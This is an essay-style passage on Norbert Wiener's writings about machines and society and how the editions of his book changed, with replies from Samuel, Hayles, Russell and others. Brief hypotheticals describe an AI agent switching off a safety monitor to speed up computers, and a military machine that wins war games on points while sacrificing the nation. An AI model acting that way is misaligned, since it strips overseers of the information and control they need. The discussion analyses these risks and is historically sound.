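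Wiener found some comfort in human variety. No machine could yet allow for everything people might do, and he thought machines could dominate only a society in the last stages of increasing entropy, where individuals no longer differed. But variety is less comforting than he supposed, because Dubarle's state worked with averages and so could put pressure on a population whose members were all different. An insurance company can likewise set its premiums without knowing which drivers will crash, because it knows roughly how many will.

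### The monkey's paw and the djinnee

Wiener's other worry applies even when the people in charge mean well. American newspapers had boasted of the country's "know-how" since the atomic bomb, but Wiener thought Americans had too little "know-what", his word for knowing which purposes to pursue. He gave the example of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano. Within a week or two, it was clear that the engineer was fascinated by the mechanism and had little interest in the music.

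Someone without know-what, the knowledge of what to aim for, may give a machine the wrong purpose, and Wiener used two stories to show what could follow. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money on a magic paw and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A decision-making machine that cannot learn is like the paw because it follows its orders literally. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman releases from a bottle an angry djinnee, or genie, that intends to kill him. A machine that learns is like the djinnee because it is not obliged to decide as its owner would.

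Literal machines and learning machines need different precautions. People can inspect a literal machine's rules before using it and work out where they lead. An inspection of a learning machine may soon be out of date, because experience changes how the machine behaves. Constraints can rule out the worst behaviour, but someone has to foresee that behaviour and describe it correctly, because a badly worded constraint can go wrong in the same way as a careless wish.

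Wiener thought that organisations, too, could carry out a bad order as literally as the monkey's paw. He argued that a bureau, an army or a corporation that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is a machine, and that it makes little difference that its parts are flesh and blood. The comparison with a machine fits staff who never question their orders. But people can refuse, as Wiener did when he withheld his wartime paper from the missile project, so he overstated his case by writing that anything used as part of a machine really is part of it.

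Wiener wrote that the danger comes "not from the machine itself but from what man makes of it", and a few pages later he warned of machines whose decisions nobody would accept. The two claims are compatible, because a machine with no ambitions of its own can still make a terrible decision, and someone still chose to rely on it.

A machine that always did what its owner really meant would solve the problem of careless wishes, but it would also be ideal for a dictator. Protecting the public from the owner requires limits on the owner's power, which no improvement in the machine can provide.

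### Too late to correct

Wiener had compared machines to the monkey's paw and the genie before the book came out, in *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), an essay for the *New York Times*. The newspaper's Sunday editor invited the piece, then asked for a rewrite. In August 1949 the newspaper wanted the first draft back to combine the two versions, but Wiener was in Mexico and gave up. A researcher found the second draft in the MIT archives in 2012, and the reporter John Markoff published excerpts the following year.

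In the essay, Wiener wrote that machines would do "what we ask them to do", whether or not we should ask for it. He also warned that the more independence people give a machine, the more it may defy their wishes. The 1954 book repeats both points in its two stories. The *Science* article of May 1960, based on a lecture he gave in Chicago the previous December, added an argument about speed.

Many people believed that a machine could produce nothing its makers had not put into it, and so they could always step in. Wiener replied that they might be able to understand the machine in principle and still understand it too late. Human action depends on feedback. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand, because no message tells him what position his body is in. Correction works only if

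time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done.

Wiener's example was a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day but can sell only 6,000. If the owner finds out after 180 days, he has 720,000 unsold bottles. He could have stopped the machine at any time but didn't know he needed to, so slow sales reports can be as dangerous as a fast computer.

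A military machine could do much more harm. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. Wiener warned that if the scoring rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine could win on points and sacrifice the nation. Where people cannot intervene in time, they have to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

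By 1960 Wiener also took the idea of machines dominating people more seriously. In the 1954 edition he had advised readers not to take the novelist Samuel Butler, who imagined machines conquering mankind in *Erewhon*, too literally. He had thought since 1949 that machines might defy people, but in 1960 he wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer" as machines become more capable.

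His best evidence was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It gave each legal move a score, which in simplified form was

score = a × lead in pieces + b × mobility + c × control of the board.

In Wiener's account, a learning program of this kind stops playing from time to time to work out which weights a, b and c best fit the games that were won, then resumes play with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. Wiener concluded that the makers of learning machines lose "completely effective control" over them.

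That was an exaggeration. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener noted that constraints limit such a program to legal moves. Samuel could not foresee its next move, but he could be sure it would be a move in checkers. The program showed that a machine can outplay its maker, but not that it can escape his control.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. It addressed Wiener by name, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

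In 1964 Samuel gave Burck a fuller version. The checkers program beat him, he said, because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. It used no knowledge that a person could not have. He added that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more understanding than the machine will have, so people would stay on top. He admitted one exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

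Samuel was right that the program contained no magic, a fair correction to Wiener's talk of slaves and genies. But Wiener's argument about speed does not depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory ruins its owner by following its instructions perfectly. Samuel's explanation even supports Wiener, because if a person needs years to check an analysis the machine does in seconds, the check will come too late.

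The phrase "put in" is also ambiguous. Samuel put in the rules for learning, and in that sense everything the program did came from him and from the games it played. But he did not put in the final weights and could not have predicted them, so a programmer can cause a result without foreseeing it. Samuel's claim about superior understanding is also weak, since he understood how to make a program learn checkers but could not play as well as it did.

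Samuel never changed his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's later concern "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had said that machines endangered people only by embodying human stupidity, not through a will of their own. Samuel's view was reasonable for the computers of 1981, most of which stored and processed records under close human direction.

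### Leaving decisions to machines

Some of Samuel's contemporaries worried mainly that people would leave too much to machines. Burck described a recent article in *Science* by the psychologist Arthur Kobler and David Johnson, of the University of Washington. They argued that a computer's neat, consistent answers tempt people to skip value judgements. For example, a program might choose a new highway's route from physical measurements and ignore how ugly the road would make the area. Like Wiener in 1960, they also feared that military systems would react too fast for the people nominally in charge to decide anything.

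Burck thought they had assumed the worst about people. He replied that a company that left its judgement to a machine would be an easy target for cleverer competitors. The threat of competition gives a business a reason to be careful, but it offers little protection against Dubarle's state, which was to be the only coordinator of everyone's decisions.

Experts still disagree about these dangers. Freethink compares Wiener with Geoffrey Hinton and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have warned about AI more recently, and names Yann LeCun among those who dispute such warnings. People could make a careless wish when instructing an AI agent, a program that acts on other computer systems. Suppose a company tells an agent to make its computers run faster, and the agent switches off a safety monitor that was slowing them down. This could happen without anyone meaning harm and without the agent having a will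 of its own. Samuel could still say that the behaviour came from something people had put in. But the company, like the patient with ataxia, has also lost the information it needs to notice the mistake.

Letting machines carry out tasks but not govern would be only a partial safeguard. A passenger who lets a machine steer a car still chooses where to go, but the bottle factory was also only completing a task, and Dubarle's state gained its power by coordinating many partial decisions, each of which might have looked like a task. Wiener did not rule out delegation, but he wrote in 1954 that a person who transfers a choice between good and evil to a machine must keep accepting "full responsibility for that choice". That is possible only if the person can still find out what the machine is doing and stop it. Keeping humans in charge would meet that condition, but it would not remove Wiener's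 fear of the governing machine, because humans were in charge of that machine from the start.

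## What changed in 1954 and how readers responded

In the 1950 edition, Wiener named the FBI, congressional committees and American businessmen as threats to freedom. Most of this criticism is missing from the 1954 edition, the version most people have read since.

### From protest to physics

Heims compared the two editions in his introduction to the 1989 reprint. In 1950 Wiener wanted to explain what machines could do and to "warn against the dangers of a purely selfish exploitation" of them. He called the book a protest against inhuman use. In the 1954 preface he gave a different theme, "the impact of the Gibbsian point of view on modern life".

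The 1954 edition opens with Gibbs's view that physics deals in probabilities, instead of with the protest. In Newton's physics, the past fixes the whole future. But nobody can measure a starting position exactly, so Gibbs worked out what would happen from every starting position that fitted the measurements. Two billiard shots that look the same can leave the balls in quite different places after a few collisions, so a physicist can at most work out how often each result will occur.

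Heims thought the new version was tighter and more orderly, but he missed the "bluntness and pungency" of the old one. He also found that several chapters had hardly changed. Mark Stahlman, who calls Wiener his godfather, described the editions as "practically different books" in *cybernetics and the Internet*, which he posted to a mailing list as Newmedia (2006). Heims is more convincing because he identified the passages that changed. Still, the cuts were large. The British edition of the 1950 text has 241 pages, while the 1954 edition has 199 smaller pages.

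### The lost ending

Both editions end by comparing the Catholic Church with the Communist Party. In 1950 Wiener wrote that these two rigid systems were crushing freedom of opinion and that the United States was developing a third. He thought American conservatives wanted to make capitalism supreme throughout the world, along with free enterprise, the "fifth freedom" that business groups had added to the four Roosevelt listed in 1941. The FBI, he wrote, had become a "political censor", a counterpart of the Soviet secret police. Teachers had to swear loyalty oaths and congressional committees investigated people's politics. Wiener called this a new inquisition, in which "ourselves without faith, we presume to punish heresy".

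The subject was topical when the book came out on 21 August 1950. Four days later, the regents of the University of California voted to dismiss 31 academics who had refused to sign an anti-Communist oath.

Wiener argued that people can tolerate propaganda and inquisitions only if an overwhelming faith lies behind them, and that Americans had copied the methods without the faith. This is a poor argument, because a teacher who loses his job is no better off if the official who dismissed him was sincere, and a sincere official may be harder to stop. Wiener had a better argument in his own account of feedback. Teachers who fear dismissal keep quiet, so a government that silences its critics to defeat Communism stops hearing about its mistakes.

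The chapter "Progress and Entropy" also became much shorter. The 1950 version had a longer history of inventions and a vivid review of progress in medicine. In it, Wiener pointed out that the United States depended on other countries for oil, copper and tin, and warned of an energy crisis unless new inventions prevented it. He also worried that synthetic foods might contain traces of substances that cause cancer. Heims considered these passages peripheral, but the energy warning was closer to the book's theory than he allowed, because burning oil literally increases entropy, whereas entropy in a law court is only an analogy. The warning also proved relevant in 1973, when Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States and American drivers queued for petrol.

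### New machines and friendlier managers

Some of the new material concerned machines that Wiener had learned about in the early 1950s. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had built the homeostat, a machine with four connected units whose needles influenced one another. If a needle swung too far, its unit switched at random to another of its 25 settings, and the switching continued until all four needles settled. The units had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations of settings, and Ashby did not need to know which ones would work. Wiener admired the idea of an "unpurposeful random mechanism which seeks for its own purpose". His description was generous, because Ashby had supplied the main purpose himself by deciding how far a needle could swing.

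W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, had built small wheeled "tortoises" that steered towards a light and moved around obstacles using only two vacuum tubes each. They supported Wiener's view that a machine needs very little equipment to behave as if it had a goal, but not the stronger view that a machine has goals in the way a person does.

Wiener also added a hopeful paragraph to the chapter on the automatic factory. Since 1950 he had attended two big meetings of managers, one of which may have been the Manhattan dinner, and was delighted that many attendees recognised the social dangers of the new technology. He wrote that he was not "as thoroughly pessimistic" as he had been when the first edition appeared. But goodwill does not remove the pressure to install whatever is profitable, and Wiener kept the chapter's forecast of a slump worse than the Depression.

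### Why the book changed

Heims attributed the milder tone mainly to the politics of 1954. That spring, a government board held hearings on J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the atomic bomb's development and later urged delaying the hydrogen bomb. The government then labelled him a security risk. Heims was not surprised that a publisher in that atmosphere would prefer a book with less about the misuse of technology and capitalist exploitation.

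The hearings are documented, but Heims inferred the publisher's preference and cited no letter or editor's note asking for cuts. The hearings may also have come too late to affect a book published the same year, although the fear of Communism was already several years old.

During the revision, Wiener was about to leave on a lecture tour of India. He was also writing the second volume of his autobiography and working on brain waves, devices to replace lost senses, and a new formulation of quantum theory. Heims concluded that Wiener paid little attention to the revision, though he "must have agreed" to the changes. That is a reasonable guess, since Wiener preferred writing new books to revising old ones. His inattention could explain why he accepted the cuts, but not who proposed them.

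Political caution does not explain all the cuts. Passages about tin and synthetic food were cut, although no congressional committee was likely to object to them. A pointed reference to McCarthyism stayed, and so did Wiener's attacks on military secrecy. A publisher who wanted a shorter, tidier paperback might have made the same cuts to "Progress and Entropy". Caution is still the most plausible explanation for the cuts to the closing pages, where Wiener had written that Communism deserved respect for "its insistence on the dignity and the rights of the worker". He had also condemned its ruthlessness, but in 1954 a hostile reader could easily have quoted only the praise.

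Stahlman has another theory, that Wiener rewrote the book and withdrew from cybernetics because he had decided it was too late to warn anyone. Posting as Newmedia, Stahlman presented this as his own conclusion and cited no statement by Wiener. The evidence is mostly against it. Wiener described himself in 1954 as less pessimistic than before, and he published new warnings in his 1960 article and again in 1964.

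### Reviewers and colleagues

The first reviewers read the political 1950 version. Three weeks before publication, Kirkus Reviews (1950) called it profound but difficult for readers without a scientific turn of mind. The reviewer admired its idealism and "sense of dignity", and listed the threat of totalitarianism in church and politics among the book's subjects.

Hunter Mead, who taught philosophy and psychology at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed the book in February 1951. He estimated that about a third of it was applied cybernetics and another third was about the social effects of technology in general. He thought the rest was just "Wiener's social and political views". He found all three parts interesting, and thought Wiener was seldom naive or dogmatic outside his own field. But his division makes it easier to see why an editor might have thought that the political passages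 did not depend on cybernetics and could be cut.

*A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of cybernetics, credits Wiener's two books with capturing the postwar mood. But Heims reports that most of Wiener's colleagues regarded him as "an eccentric at best" on everything except mathematics. They were offended or embarrassed by his views, and most of all by his open refusal to do military work, which he had announced in the *Atlantic* letter. Albert Einstein thought the refusal exemplary, but people dismissed Einstein as politically unschooled too.

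Heims does not name these colleagues, so it is hard to tell what they objected to. Some may have disagreed about the Soviet threat. Many also had a practical interest in the question, because the government was now paying for much of their research. Wiener avoided such money, but he remained a professor at MIT, which depended heavily on it.

Wiener had already had a similar argument with his mentor, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. In 1940 Hardy wrote that real mathematics was harmless, and that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Wiener called this "pure escapism". He was right about the examples, since physicists were already working on turning matter into energy, and number theory later became the basis of widely used ciphers. Colleagues who trusted Wiener's mathematics but ignored his opinions on its use were separating mathematics from its consequences,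 as Hardy had.

### Player Piano

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut took Wiener more seriously. Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut* traces Vonnegut's early story about Professor Barnhouse, an antiwar scientist, to Wiener's example. In January 1947 Wiener had made national news by cancelling a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for the event.

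Vonnegut was working for General Electric in 1949 when he saw a computer-operated milling machine that could cut parts for jet engines. His first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), describes a country where such machines do nearly everything. The plot resembles Wiener's wartime forecast. While most Americans are away fighting a third world war, managers and engineers automate the factories, and ten years later most people have no useful work. One character credits Wiener by name with the idea of a second industrial revolution. Another, the machinist Rudy Hertz, has lost his trade to machines that repeat his recorded movements, much as General Electric's record-playback system did with machinists' movements.

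Wiener mainly feared that displaced workers would have no wages. Vonnegut's characters have houses and appliances but no reason to feel useful. In 1973 he told an interviewer that there was nothing vicious about letting a little box make decisions, but that it was a pity for people who got their dignity from their work. If he was right, the profits that Wiener wanted to secure for the auto workers' union would have solved only part of the problem. At the end of the novel, rioters wreck the machines and then voluntarily start repairing them. They enjoy the work, even though it will restore the system that replaced them.

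According to the blog Moon Traveller Herald (2024), Vonnegut sent Wiener the galleys of his novel, and Wiener objected to a character who had John von Neumann's name. "Why don't you change the name?" he asked. The published novel still has a character called Ludwig von Neumann, a political science professor who helps lead the revolt.

### Translations

The French translation of Wiener's book came out in 1952, so it must have followed the 1950 text. Spanish and Russian translations appeared in 1958, and Serbo-Croatian, Italian and Greek ones between 1964 and 1970. Stahlman believes that translators generally used the 1954 edition. If so, most foreign readers did not see the original ending either.

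E. G. Panfilov's Russian translation marked a sharp change in official attitudes. As late as 1954, a Soviet philosophical dictionary had defined cybernetics as a reactionary pseudoscience. Soviet mathematicians defended it in print the next year, and by 1958 a Moscow publisher could publish Wiener's popular book. It appeared as *Kibernetika i obshchestvo* ("Cybernetics and Society"), the original subtitle without the phrase about human beings.

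### Where a person ends

Hayles (1999), in *Liberal Subjectivity Imperiled*, argued that Wiener's science undermined the free individual he wanted to protect. She cited Gregory Bateson, who asked his students whether a blind man's cane is part of him. Most thought a person ends at the skin. But if flows of information define a system, the man and his cane belong to one system, because he gets information about the street through the cane. Wiener himself described people as "patterns that perpetuate themselves", like whirlpools in a river, because the body keeps replacing the matter it is made of.

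In Hayles's account, Wiener coped with this by dividing machines into good and bad. Good machines adapt through feedback, as free people do, while bad ones are rigid and turn people into cogs. She thought this let him blame rigid machines for militarism and oppression and overlook the part his own work played in them. The anti-aircraft predictor strongly supports her view, because it was meant to adjust to the pilot and help kill him. But Wiener did not overlook the danger entirely, since he warned in the same book that chess-playing machines could lead to military ones, and he had stopped doing military work.

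Hayles also criticised the comparison between people and machines. In 1943 Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had proposed judging whether an animal's or machine's behaviour is purposeful only by watching it from outside. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected that a submarine towed by a boat would then count as pursuing the boat. Wiener and Rosenblueth correctly replied that the submarine has no feedback, but to say so they had to consider how it works, which their method was supposed to avoid. Hayles concluded that people and machines seemed so alike partly because the method left out their differences.

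She was unfair to write that Wiener had no remedy for the automatic factory except the platitude that people must not let machines take over, since he had offered Reuther two specific courses of action. The problem of the cane is also less serious for Wiener than she suggests. His protest depends on who gives the orders and who can answer back, and neither requires a sharp boundary around the body. A blind man with a cane still decides where to walk, while a worker who only carries out a machine's orders has lost that freedom.

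### Possible Minds and the anniversary edition

The literary agent John Brockman asked 25 thinkers to respond to Wiener's book in light of modern AI. Lloyd (2019), a physicist at MIT, called Wiener's book "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong" in *Possible Minds*. He thought Wiener had failed to foresee how far digital computers would develop, but he valued the warning that a democracy endangers itself when it fights totalitarianism with totalitarian weapons. Wiener made that case most fully in the closing pages of the 1950 edition.

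Other contributors disagreed about which of Wiener's fears deserved attention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell addressed the problem of giving a machine the wrong purpose. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that technology decides whether a society is free, and gave more weight to its ideas and norms. Governments ran police states long before they had computers, which gives his view some support. But he and Wiener are closer on this point than they seem, because Wiener had also written that political leaders could control people without a governing machine.

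Mariner Classics published the 75th-anniversary edition of Wiener's book on 12 August 2025, with an introduction by Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, a book about AI and human values. The publisher quotes Christian calling Wiener the "progenitor of contemporary AI-safety discourse". That description suits what Wiener wrote about the monkey's paw and, in 1960, about machines too fast to correct, but it fits the 1950 edition's protest against employers and officials less well.

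Wiener ended the 1950 edition with the attack on American anti-Communism and the hope that Americans could still "reverse the tide of the moment". The publisher also states, incorrectly, that he ended it with the warning that "the choice of good and evil knocks at our door".
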